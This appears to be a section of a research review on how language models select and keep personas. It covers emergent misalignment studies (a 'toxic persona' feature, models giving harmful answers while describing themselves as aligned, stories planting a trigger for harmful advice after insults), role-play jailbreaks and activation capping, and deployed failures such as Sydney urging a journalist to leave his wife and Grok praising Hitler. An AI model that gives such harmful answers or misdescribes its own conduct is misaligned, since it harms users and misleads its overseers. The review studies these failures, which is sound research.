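Beckmann and Butlin looked for persistence more directly. As a model processes a conversation, it stores some of its activations for each word or part of a word and reuses them when it writes later words. A persona could therefore persist through these stored activations as well as through the text.

In one experiment, researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted a persona called Aura. They left every word unchanged but edited the stored activations from the model's own replies, moving them about 15% towards the Assistant in some of its layers. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. They also asked 12 other questions and had a model score the answers from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The edit lowered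 the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

This is good evidence that a model's past activations can influence its present persona, even when the latest message stays the same. It doesn't show how strong that influence usually is, because the edit may have both weakened the trace of Aura and added a push towards the Assistant. The score also stayed above zero, which suggests the text still had an effect.

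In a second experiment, they used activation capping to hold the activations near the Assistant end of the axis, but only while the model was writing. The model's position on the axis hardly changed while it processed the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading those messages, then reconstructs its own persona when it replies. A model's persona may therefore have to start again at every turn, unlike a robot's behaviour, which can stay in control until another replaces it. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary because both experiments used one model and one conversation.

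### Persona features

Training, unlike conversation, changes a model's weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examines what happens inside GPT-4o when training on bad advice or insecure code makes it broadly misaligned. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to represent a recognisable idea. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after this training, and then the ten of those that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.

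The strongest of the ten features was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Several of the other nine features represented kinds of sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. So few examples seem unlikely to teach a model to be a good assistant from scratch. More probably, the helpful Assistant was still available and the training made the model return to it.

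On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after further training. The model that learned from health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that learned from secure code. Further training may therefore change a model's character without removing the original bad habit.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Increasing a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas training on bad examples had made at most 35% misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text that activated such features found many stories about villains and domination.

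Training on these stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. If emergent misalignment selects a villain that the model already knows, the stories might be expected to bring it out too. A defender of the persona selection model could say that a story about a villain isn't evidence that the Assistant is one. The difference might also come from the wording of the machine-written questions and answers.

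### Habits that no character had

Training on stories can change how the Assistant behaves in some conditions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 machine-written stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training, the model gave such advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

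The researchers then trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories about helpful and dismissive characters. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows, or the other way round. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the preference reversed. The model had therefore learned both habits, and which one appeared depended on its current persona.

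In another experiment, one kind of character was sarcastic, used lists and ended replies in French. As the system prompt asked for more of these features, that character's habit generally became more common and the ordinary helper's became rarer. The model seems to select a persona by degree of resemblance rather than by switching between finished modules, so a persona can be close to several characters at once.

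*Story Imprinting* also presents these results as complicating the persona selection model. Characters from pretraining are unlikely to have a habit of changing the subject to bees, and a story about two people doesn't directly show what the Assistant is like. Training can apparently attach a new habit to a whole kind of character, including the Assistant.

### Harmful actions, harmless self-descriptions

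An intact malicious persona should probably be malicious in most of what it does. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each, and had it choose whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better.

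The three models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice were consistent. They gave at least one harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent personas.

The models that learned from insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Weckauff and colleagues call these inverted personas. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful.

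This mismatch between what the model does and how it describes itself resembles Sengers's underintegration between functions, as in the agent that could say a word but not understand it. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in the activations, so one can change without the other.

But a single deceitful character could also give harmful advice, claim to be good and deny having written the worst answers. The inverted persona's self-descriptions might also be a habit left over from the original Assistant, which had learned to describe itself as helpful. The models' self-assessments had moved slightly towards misalignment, which suggests a partial change but doesn't show which explanation is right.

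### When characters become less distinct

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. The researchers asked models to answer a moral values questionnaire as each of 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each persona rated 30 statements from 0 to 5, ten times. They compared four model families before training, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

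| Measure | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers of 0 or 5 | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o's repeated answers that differed by four points or more, out of 3,000 sets | 0 | 2 | 109 |
| Average loss of consistency, four families | – | 60% | 75% |

After the models were trained on insecure code, their personas gave more extreme answers and were less likely to repeat them. The models scored about the same as before on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

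Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions in Qwen3-235B's activations distinguished 1,000 personas. If λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i, the effective number of directions is:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The measure equals 4 when four directions have equal variation, but only 1.9 when one of them has seven times as much variation as each of the other three. It would not change if every persona moved the same distance towards a villain. In the model's final layer, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code.

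The answers also differed from those of a simple villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most models trained on insecure code rated these and other values highly when they weren't playing a role.

The evidence for damage is weaker than it first appears. Harmless training alone caused most of the loss of consistency, and training on insecure code added only about 15 percentage points. The personas' average answers also moved further apart after training on insecure code, which is odd if the model was losing the ability to distinguish them, although more extreme ratings could explain it. The change in activations was measured in one model and was very small outside the last layers.

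### Wrong choice or damaged parts

A conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, so damage to them can't explain a change of persona during one. When Qwen moved towards Aura, or returned from the insider-trading broker to the Assistant, the same model could still produce both personas. Selection between personas explains these results better than damage does, though it needn't involve a separate arbiter.

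Emergent misalignment is harder to attribute to selection or damage because training alters the weights. The case for selection is strongest where a small change has a broad effect, as when Wang and colleagues adjusted one feature or used health advice to repair a model that had learned from insecure code. A system prompt that brings out a different learned habit is also evidence for selection. We would expect damage to produce inconsistent answers within a persona and fewer directions that distinguish personas. The inverted personas could fit either account.

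Costa and Vicente accept that a model might shift towards a darker character and also become worse at playing every character. Wang and colleagues' repair doesn't rule this out, because they measured whether the model stopped giving harmful answers, not whether it could still keep 100 personas distinct.

Giving Costa and Vicente's questionnaire to a repaired model would help to tell the two apart. If its personas were still inconsistent, the repair would have corrected the choice of character without restoring the ability to play the others. Costa and Vicente propose the opposite experiment, which would train a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep its original answers to the questionnaire. If the Assistant still became malicious, a change of character would be enough to cause emergent misalignment, even if the personas stayed distinct.

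## Persona and switching failures in deployed assistants

Researchers can repeat an experimental conversation with one thing changed, but when an assistant fails in everyday use, outsiders usually have only a few screenshots and the company's explanation. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) presents 20 cases of abnormal behaviour in AI models as medical-style case reports, eight of them from field observations of deployed agents. By Jeong's own grading, most of the evidence is weak. Only one case reached the level of a controlled experiment, and none had been independently replicated. A few failures with traceable causes are more useful than this longer list.

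Suppose a robot runs out of power in the middle of a room. Its arbiter may have selected cleaning over recharging despite a low battery reading, the reading may never have reached the arbiter, or the arbiter may have selected recharging but the recharging behaviour drove the robot the wrong way. An assistant can similarly fail in selecting a persona, in the information that selection depends on, or in the persona itself.

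### The agent that stopped being Paul

Paul was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. A scheduler also sent it messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check whether anything needed doing. If nothing did, it replied with a fixed acknowledgement.

In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent the agent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied that it couldn't message the user on Discord, and it referred to Paul, its own persona, as someone else. The user pointed out that they were reading its reply on Discord, and on the next turn the agent talked like Paul again.

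In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, health informatics researcher David Fraile Navarro investigated the incident. He first tested whether the heartbeats, dozens of automatic exchanges, had gradually displaced the persona, as practical requests seem to do in long conversations. He rebuilt the incident with the same model version, heartbeat prompt and message format, and also replayed the original conversation word for word. In 46 trials, the agent never failed.

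In all of those trials, the system prompt contained the persona on every turn, but in the real deployment it didn't. Paul ran on OpenClaw, a program for always-on agents, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. The underlying software didn't save the addition. When Fraile Navarro recorded what the model received in a two-turn session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters were the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the details of the chat channel. The conversation history was still complete.

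A February 2026 version of OpenClaw's *CLI backends* documentation page supports this explanation, because the default settings for Claude send the system prompt only on the first turn.

### What happens without the prompt

Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with the persona in the system prompt either on every turn or only on the first. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. A session failed if the agent included the heartbeat acknowledgement in its reply to the user, didn't recognise the channel it was using, or treated Paul as someone else.

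None of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed. Without it, 37 of 40 did:

| Heartbeats before the greeting | Failed sessions, out of 10 | Sessions in which the agent sent only the acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 |

One heartbeat was enough to cause the failures in every session, and more heartbeats only changed their form. After one heartbeat, the agent often sent the user only the acknowledgement, while after 15 it explained at greater length that the message was for Paul.

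Losing the prompt wasn't always enough to cause a failure either. In another experiment, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation rich in Paul's persona, then removed the persona from the system prompt. In 20 sessions, the agent never treated Paul as someone else. The conversation seems to have kept the persona going for at least one more turn. But the heartbeats were automatic and contained very little about Paul, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

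When the system prompt again contained the persona for the user's greeting, the agent answered as Paul in all 10 sessions. In five further conversations, Fraile Navarro removed the persona for one turn and restored it for the next, and each time the agent went from treating Paul as someone else to speaking as Paul. This is strong evidence that the agent treated Paul as someone else because the persona was missing, since everything earlier in the conversation stayed the same.

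### An apparent recovery

In the original incident, the user's correction seemed to bring Paul back. When Fraile Navarro sent the same correction in the 37 failed sessions, ordinary conversation resumed in only 13. More often, the agent treated the correction as another message for someone else. One reply began, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

Even the agents that resumed normal conversation had usually not become Paul again. When Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. Another 13 identified themselves as Claude without accepting Paul as who they were, and the other 4 described Paul as a name or role that Claude had. In the comparison group, whose system prompt had contained the persona throughout, all 17 answered as Paul, while mentioning that they ran on Claude.

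These counts come from a second scoring scheme. The scheme Fraile Navarro chose in advance didn't make clear how to score answers that mentioned both names, and human and model scorers gave those answers different scores. But the counts under the original scheme were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

The persona can also disappear without any visible failure. When 10 agents without the persona prompt received a greeting that didn't address them as Paul, none treated Paul as someone else, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked. The name in the greeting had therefore exposed the change without causing it. The 20 good results after a persona-rich conversation may also be too favourable, because they count only visible failures. Some of those agents might have called themselves Claude if asked.

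A second fault made the problem harder to notice. OpenClaw removed heartbeat acknowledgements from the start and end of replies before delivering them. By Fraile Navarro's count, the user would have received nothing at all for 9 of the 37 failed replies. Another 19 would have arrived without the acknowledgement that showed something was wrong.

### Representing a persona and enacting it

Fraile Navarro distinguishes between representing a persona and enacting it. A model represents a persona, such as Paul, if the conversation contains information about him that the model can use. It enacts Paul if it speaks as Paul, so that "I" in its replies refers to him.

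The failed agents represented Paul well. They declined to answer the greeting because they recognised that it was for him. A robot's feeding behaviour has no such split between representing a behaviour and carrying it out, because the robot has no description of feeding apart from the module that does it. A language model works from text, and the same record of a conversation can be its own past or somebody else's.

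The failure came from missing input to selection. The persona itself was sound, since it returned as soon as the system prompt contained it. There is also little reason to blame the selection, because models learn to give the system prompt priority and the prompt on the resumed turns no longer mentioned Paul. The agents fell back on Claude, the same default Assistant that Lu and colleagues located in models' activations. A recent conversation full of Paul apparently gave the agents enough evidence to keep the persona, but a heartbeat did not.

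That explanation fits a contest between personas that each have a certain amount of support, as in the drive schemes, but the experiments don't show that such a contest takes place in the model. They used one model and one set of software, starting from one incident. Fraile Navarro ran the heartbeats in quick succession, so the results don't show what happens over days. An agent's answer about who it is may not predict what it will do, and nobody measured whether the agents that called themselves Claude also handled Paul's tasks differently.

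The practical problem wasn't limited to Paul. Three months later, other OpenClaw users reported that resumed sessions behaved like ordinary Claude, and OpenClaw's developers began sending the persona on every turn by default. By July, OpenClaw's listed defaults for Claude no longer included the setting that sent the persona only on the first turn, but its example for connecting another program still did. Anyone who copied that example could recreate the fault if the other program didn't store the system prompt.

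### Lost reasoning in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar fault in the spring of 2026. It normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each change to the code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change on 26 March that was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, keeping only the latest part.

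The model kept working with less and less information about why it had chosen its current course. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and it chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The persona hadn't changed, but the model was again missing input, this time for choosing what to do next. Adding a bias towards continuing could have made the repetition worse, even though an observer might have called the problem a lack of persistence.

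The bug also shows why users' reports are poor evidence about causes. Anthropic made two other changes in the same period. It lowered the default amount of reasoning from 4 March to 7 April, and on 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

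Together with other changes to the system prompt, the instruction to be brief made the model worse at coding. The arbitration rules predict this kind of fault, in which an addition changes something apparently unrelated. Weeks of testing hadn't revealed a problem, but Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and found that the instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

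### GPT-5's automatic switching

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, used a router to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, according to the *GPT-5 system card*. The router was a separate arbiter between separate models, so in this respect GPT-5 resembled the old robots more closely than a single model with many personas does. Nobody can identify an arbiter inside Claude that chose between Paul and the default Assistant.

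The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and which answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handled their requests.

The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router, or "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported the same explanation. Altman also promised to adjust when the router switched between models, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to select the reasoning model manually.

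Altman didn't explain why the switcher broke or how many answers it affected. Hard questions most likely went to the fast model. If so, the fault was in how the system chose between models, because the reasoning model was still there and could have answered them. Brooks designed his robots so that the lower layers would keep working when a higher one produced nothing, which is usually an advantage. In ChatGPT, a similar fallback would have hidden the failure, since users saw one product called GPT-5 and concluded that it wasn't very good.

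The change to the boundary suggests that the router also made some poor choices when it was working, though OpenAI gave no figures. The router may also have made individual answers inconsistent. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes the computer scientist Jiaxuan You, who believed that it sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined their answers, which would let contradictions through. That would be interference between active behaviours, but Jiaxuan You couldn't confirm it, and OpenAI describes the router as choosing a model, not as splitting questions.

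The router may also have dithered. The inputs that OpenAI lists for it don't include which model gave the previous answer, so a conversation near the boundary between the two models could have switched back and forth. A count of switches within conversations would show whether this happened, but OpenAI's descriptions of the router don't include one.

### What a working router couldn't fix

Many of the complaints about GPT-5 were unrelated to the outage. Goldman reports that some users were upset about losing older models they had treated as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Others resented having no control over which model they got. William Falcon, who runs an AI company, thought people were mainly upset because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

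The order of OpenAI's changes helps to separate these problems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that on 12 August, users gained a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users. This let users overrule the router or avoid it. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved and professional. Those users saw a fault in the persona itself, which perfect routing wouldn't have corrected.

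OpenAI later also used the router to send parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, much as an alarm in Scheutz and Andronache's agents could interrupt ordinary behaviour. By 3 October, OpenAI had trained the fast model to handle these messages equally well, so the router began sending them to that model for a quicker answer. A sudden switch may be the right response to a user's distress. ChatGPT named the active model when asked, but a user who didn't ask might notice only that the tone had changed.

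On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, to the reasoning model. They would get the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of people and that their new default was also the cheapest model in the series. Cost may therefore have influenced the decision, so the removal is weak evidence that automatic selection had failed. In March 2026, users on the higher plans could still turn on automatic switching in the settings.

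OpenAI had said from the start that it planned to combine the two models into one. In October 2026 it introduced GPT-6 to the chat part of ChatGPT. On the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, all the settings from "Instant" to "Extra High" reasoning appeared to use a single model, GPT-6 Sol. With that arrangement, something still has to decide how long the model thinks, but a wrong decision no longer switches the conversation to a different model.

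### Sydney and Grok

There is much less evidence about what caused two better-known failures. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in conversations of 15 or more questions, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The company soon limited conversations to five exchanges.

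By Microsoft's account, this was mainly a fault in selection, in which the conversation influenced the chatbot more than the intended persona did. Later experiments make that plausible, since questions about a model's own experience tend to move it away from the Assistant, and Roose had asked the chatbot about its hidden desires. But Microsoft didn't publish a test that separated the effect of a conversation's length from that of its subject, and the new limit restricted both. The intended persona may also have been unstable from the start.

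Grok, xAI's assistant, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software that prepared Grok's replies, which was active for 16 hours. The change gave the model outdated instructions, including to match the tone of a post and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Grok then copied the views in extremist posts.

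If xAI's account is right, the main fault was in the persona those instructions defined. Paul's model had lost the description of the character it was supposed to play, while Grok had one that xAI didn't want it to follow. The instruction to match a post's tone also let each user influence which character answered. A bias towards continuing wouldn't have helped, because the first reply to an extremist post could already be extreme.

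xAI also said that the underlying language model wasn't involved, which is harder to accept. The instructions asked for bluntness and a matching tone, and a model with firmer limits might have followed them without praising Hitler.

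## Which remedies carry over to language models

OpenClaw's developers fixed Paul's fault by sending the persona on every turn. This is a good fix for one known fault, but the builders of robots and animated characters wanted remedies that would prevent whole classes of faults. Most of those remedies resemble something in current language-model systems.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, reviewed how far language agents had adopted mechanisms from older cognitive architectures by July 2026. They compared ten of these architectures with eight families of general software for building agents and 42 more specialised systems. They graded each match from 0, where only the idea is similar, to 4, where experience changes how the mechanism works later. Most of the older architectures had at least one counterpart graded 3 or 4. But builders had often developed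 these counterparts independently, and they tended to adopt one part of a mechanism without the connections that made it useful.

The grades are provisional and come from a single coder. Each grade reflects the deepest example Fan and Lan found, so a high grade doesn't mean the mechanism is common. The review doesn't cover Brooks's subsumption architecture or free-flow hierarchies. Fan and Lan also don't claim that any of the older mechanisms improves performance.

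### Persistence

The mechanism in the review most similar to a persistence bonus comes from BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents. A BDI agent turns some of its goals into intentions and keeps each one until a condition for dropping it is met, such as achieving the goal or finding it impossible. Like the bonus, this makes the agent's behaviour depend on what it is already doing, but the designer also specifies when it should stop. The animal with a bonus of 15 kept eating in front of a predator because its rule included no such condition.

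Fan and Lan found several language agents with explicit intentions. One of them, the Cognitive Control Architecture, keeps a graph of what the agent intends to do, detects deviations from it and judges them in a separate step. Fan and Lan graded these systems at level 3, which means that a trigger carries out the control action automatically, but none had a general way to continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend and abandon a commitment. Besides naming the current task in the agent's memory, the software also has to record why the commitment still holds and which event would end it.

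These commitments concern tasks, but a persona could have one too, such as "remain Paul until the user asks for someone else or reports an emergency". Sending the persona on every turn is simpler and has good evidence behind it. This supports the persona that the developer chose even if the model has slipped into another character, whereas a true persistence bias would keep the model in that other character.

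More persistence would also make some faults worse, such as the carry-over from long coding sessions and the obedience to withdrawn instructions.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed a remedy for persona drift that looks like persistence at first. Activation capping edits a model's activations while it runs, so that the model can't move too far from its default Assistant persona. At each chosen layer, the update is:

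h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h,v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v raises the position by 3, to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The edit changes only the position on this axis. An angel persona and a demon persona equally far from the Assistant along it are therefore shifted by the same amount, and their differences in other directions stay the same at that layer.

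To choose τ, Lu and colleagues looked at the positions on the axis of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and others from models playing characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th, which they describe as roughly the default Assistant's average position, gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. The default Assistant is near one end of the axis, so they presumably counted the percentile from that end, which would put most role-play below the floor. They found that they had to cap several layers at once for a useful effect, and chose layers 46 to 53 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

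The test of capping used 1,100 harmful requests, each combined with an instruction to play a character who would probably comply. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

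That is a large reduction, but a model that started in this range would still give harmful answers about 26% to 35% of the time. The result probably also overstates the reduction slightly, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests.

They also replayed conversations in which the models had gone wrong. In one, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the user's messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The user was another model whose messages were fixed in the replay, so a real user might have responded differently once Llama's replies changed.

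Capping sets a floor but doesn't add persistence, because the formula doesn't use the model's previous position. If a model would otherwise alternate between positions 9 and 2, a floor of 5 makes it alternate between 9 and 5. The swings get smaller, but the model changes direction just as often. Similarly, a rule that no behaviour may drive the robot within 10 centimetres of a wall doesn't stop the robot dithering in the middle of the room.

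A version with persistence would base the limit on the previous reply, for example by letting the position fall by at most 2 each time. This would slow unwanted drift, but a model at position 7 would need five replies to reach a pirate persona at −3, even if the user asked for it.

With a fixed floor of 5, the model never fully takes on the role of the pirate. This may be a drawback, and none of the four tests of ability measures it, because none of them involves playing a character. A capped model can still play a role to some extent. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen in the insider-trading conversation, it still acted as the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. But asking for a particular literary voice is one of the ordinary requests that move a model away from the Assistant, so a novelist who wants a frightening murderer may get one who sounds too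 much like the Assistant.

A developer could lower the floor for approved characters, but attackers also often start by asking for a character. Researchers could fairly easily measure how much role-play suffers by having readers compare capped and uncapped versions of the same character without knowing which is which. They also need to test the method on stronger models and on models that reason before answering. Lu and colleagues regard its use in real products as an open problem.

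### Fixed priority with interrupts

Instruction-hierarchy training has made models better at ranking instructions, though still not reliable. The software around the model can also enforce a ranking. Fan and Lan describe released tools, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, that can interrupt an agent, resume it or require approval for an action. If the code requires a person's approval before any payment, that rule applies whichever persona the model has adopted and however persuasive the request was. Brooks's robots used the same mechanism, with priorities built into the connections so that no message from a lower level could change them.

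An interrupt also needs a trigger. A program can easily detect that an agent is about to delete a file, but detecting whether a user's remark about pills is a joke takes roughly as much understanding as answering it. The detector therefore probably has to be another language model, with errors of its own. Some of the agents in the review ask for help when their uncertainty is high, which works only if a model's uncertainty is high when it is about to make a mistake.

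Fixed priority therefore carries over well to actions and less well to manner, because code can block a payment but there is no comparable way to block sarcasm.

### Modules that sense and stop one another

Sengers's metalevel controls let behaviours check on and delete one another, but the personas of a single model have no equivalent controls over each other. An agent built from several language-model modules is much more like the old designs, because a programmer writes each module and decides what it can do to the others.

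*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots of this kind. Each is built from modules, small programs that run at the same time. Each module has one job and often its own prompt to a language model. A module can send another a text message that makes it start, stop or change what it is doing, an idea the researchers took from Brooks's subsumption architecture. All the modules can also search a shared store of memories.

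The simpler robot, Plantbot, is a mobile base carrying a living plant. Its modules interpret input from the camera, microphone and soil sensor, decide on movements, and talk to people. In an earlier version, a central chat module combined all the reports and drove the robot. In the new version, the modules coordinate through the shared memory, and the chat module only handles conversation. The robot no longer depends on one module, but the reports are no longer combined in one place. If the action module retrieves an older memory than the chat module does, the robot could say one thing and do another.

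ALTER3 is a humanoid robot with more than 20 modules, one of which writes reports on the state of the others. Several modules run or stay idle depending on these reports, and another module rewrites the prompts of the most important modules. This goes further than Sengers's controls, because one module can change another's instructions in words that nobody wrote in advance.

Maruyama and colleagues ran ALTER3 for 14 hours at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, where visitors could talk to it. When it was alone, it adjusted its own prompts while examining its hands. The researchers write that the combination of active modules stayed coherent over long periods, and they present a record of which modules were active and samples of the modules' text. This record shows that the modules switched on and off, but not that the reports made the robot coherent. To test that, the researchers would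 need to run the robot with the reports disabled and compare the number of contradictions.

The samples show how easily one module's output spreads to another. Three of ALTER3's modules hold an inner dialogue, and one of them generated a complaint that thinking was tiring and a proposal to juggle flaming torches to keep people's attention. The proposal also appears in the robot's autobiography, which a different module writes, along with an estimate that the juggling would be 73% spectacle and 27% chaos.

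*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that modules can each work correctly and still fail together, because they rely on incompatible assumptions that none of them checks. The Woggles' builders ran into this with behaviours that each worked alone. Writing the modules in English doesn't remove the problem and may make the assumptions harder to find.

Fan and Lan's review suggests what these agents still lack. In LIDA, an older architecture, groups of processes compete for a small shared workspace, and the winning content goes to all the other groups. A message-passing system has no such competition, so it can deliver five incompatible proposals as efficiently as one. Another system, Global Workspace Agents, does select content for a limited workspace and broadcast it, but it doesn't learn from results which content to admit.

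Monitoring has a similar gap. In the MIDCA architecture, a second process examines what the agent has been doing, diagnoses faults and can replace the method the agent is using. Logging a change of persona does not by itself correct it. The closest systems that Fan and Lan reviewed revised their methods between trials, but none could replace a faulty method during a run. ALTER3 is interesting despite the thin evidence because its prompt rewriting does act during a run.

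### A slowly changing global state

ALTER3 also has something like Attila's hormones. Its autobiography changes continually, drawing on the 20 most recent memories, and influences how the robot talks to people. Its developers didn't give it a fixed personality.

Brooks could calculate how long Attila's panic would last, but nobody can do this for a paragraph that a language model keeps rewriting. If several visitors in a row are rude, their remarks may fill most of the 20 memories and could change the robot's character for all later visitors.

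A single model seems to have little that works like a hormone. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotion concepts, and pushing the activations along these directions changed the model's behaviour. But the directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, which might be a fictional character's or the user's, and didn't maintain a lasting mood.

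A developer could instead keep the state outside the model. Suppose a program sets a number to 10 when a child mentions swallowing pills, and lowers it by 2 after each reply. While the number is above 3, the program instructs the assistant to stay out of its pirate role. The assistant would be serious for four replies, even if the child's next message asked for more pirates.

This would be Attila's mechanism almost unchanged, and it would be easy to build. It would also have the same disadvantage, because the child couldn't see the number and might not understand why the pirate had gone. Neither the emotion directions nor ALTER3's autobiography is evidence that such a counter would help.

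### Why combined preferences may be wrong for personas

The free-flow hierarchy performed best in Tyrrell's comparison, in large part because one action can serve several needs. Language agents face some similar choices. Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration, a system in Fan and Lan's review, decides whether to answer, look something up, use a tool, check its work or stop. It weighs each option's expected gain against the resources it would use, the agent's uncertainty and whether the step would repeat earlier work. This is similar to the voting in Rosenblatt's vehicles.

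The choice of a persona is different. The hungry and thirsty animal does well to go east because there is both food and water there. Suppose instead that the tutor who only asks questions and the editor who only corrects text each score three possible replies to a student's essay:

| Reply | Tutor | Editor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct the sentence | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
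| Give the correction as a question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Summing the scores selects the mixed reply, which gives away the answer the tutor was supposed to withhold and leaves the student to extract the correction from a question. One such reply may still be acceptable. But a tutor is useful because it behaves like a tutor over a whole lesson, and scores for single replies don't measure this. The animal doesn't have this problem, since its food is just as nutritious if it took an inconsistent route to get there.

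Combining personas word by word would be worse. If each of ten distinctive words came from one of two personas chosen by coin toss, all ten would come from the same persona only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, the words a model has already written make it more likely to continue in the same voice, so its text tends to stay in one voice.

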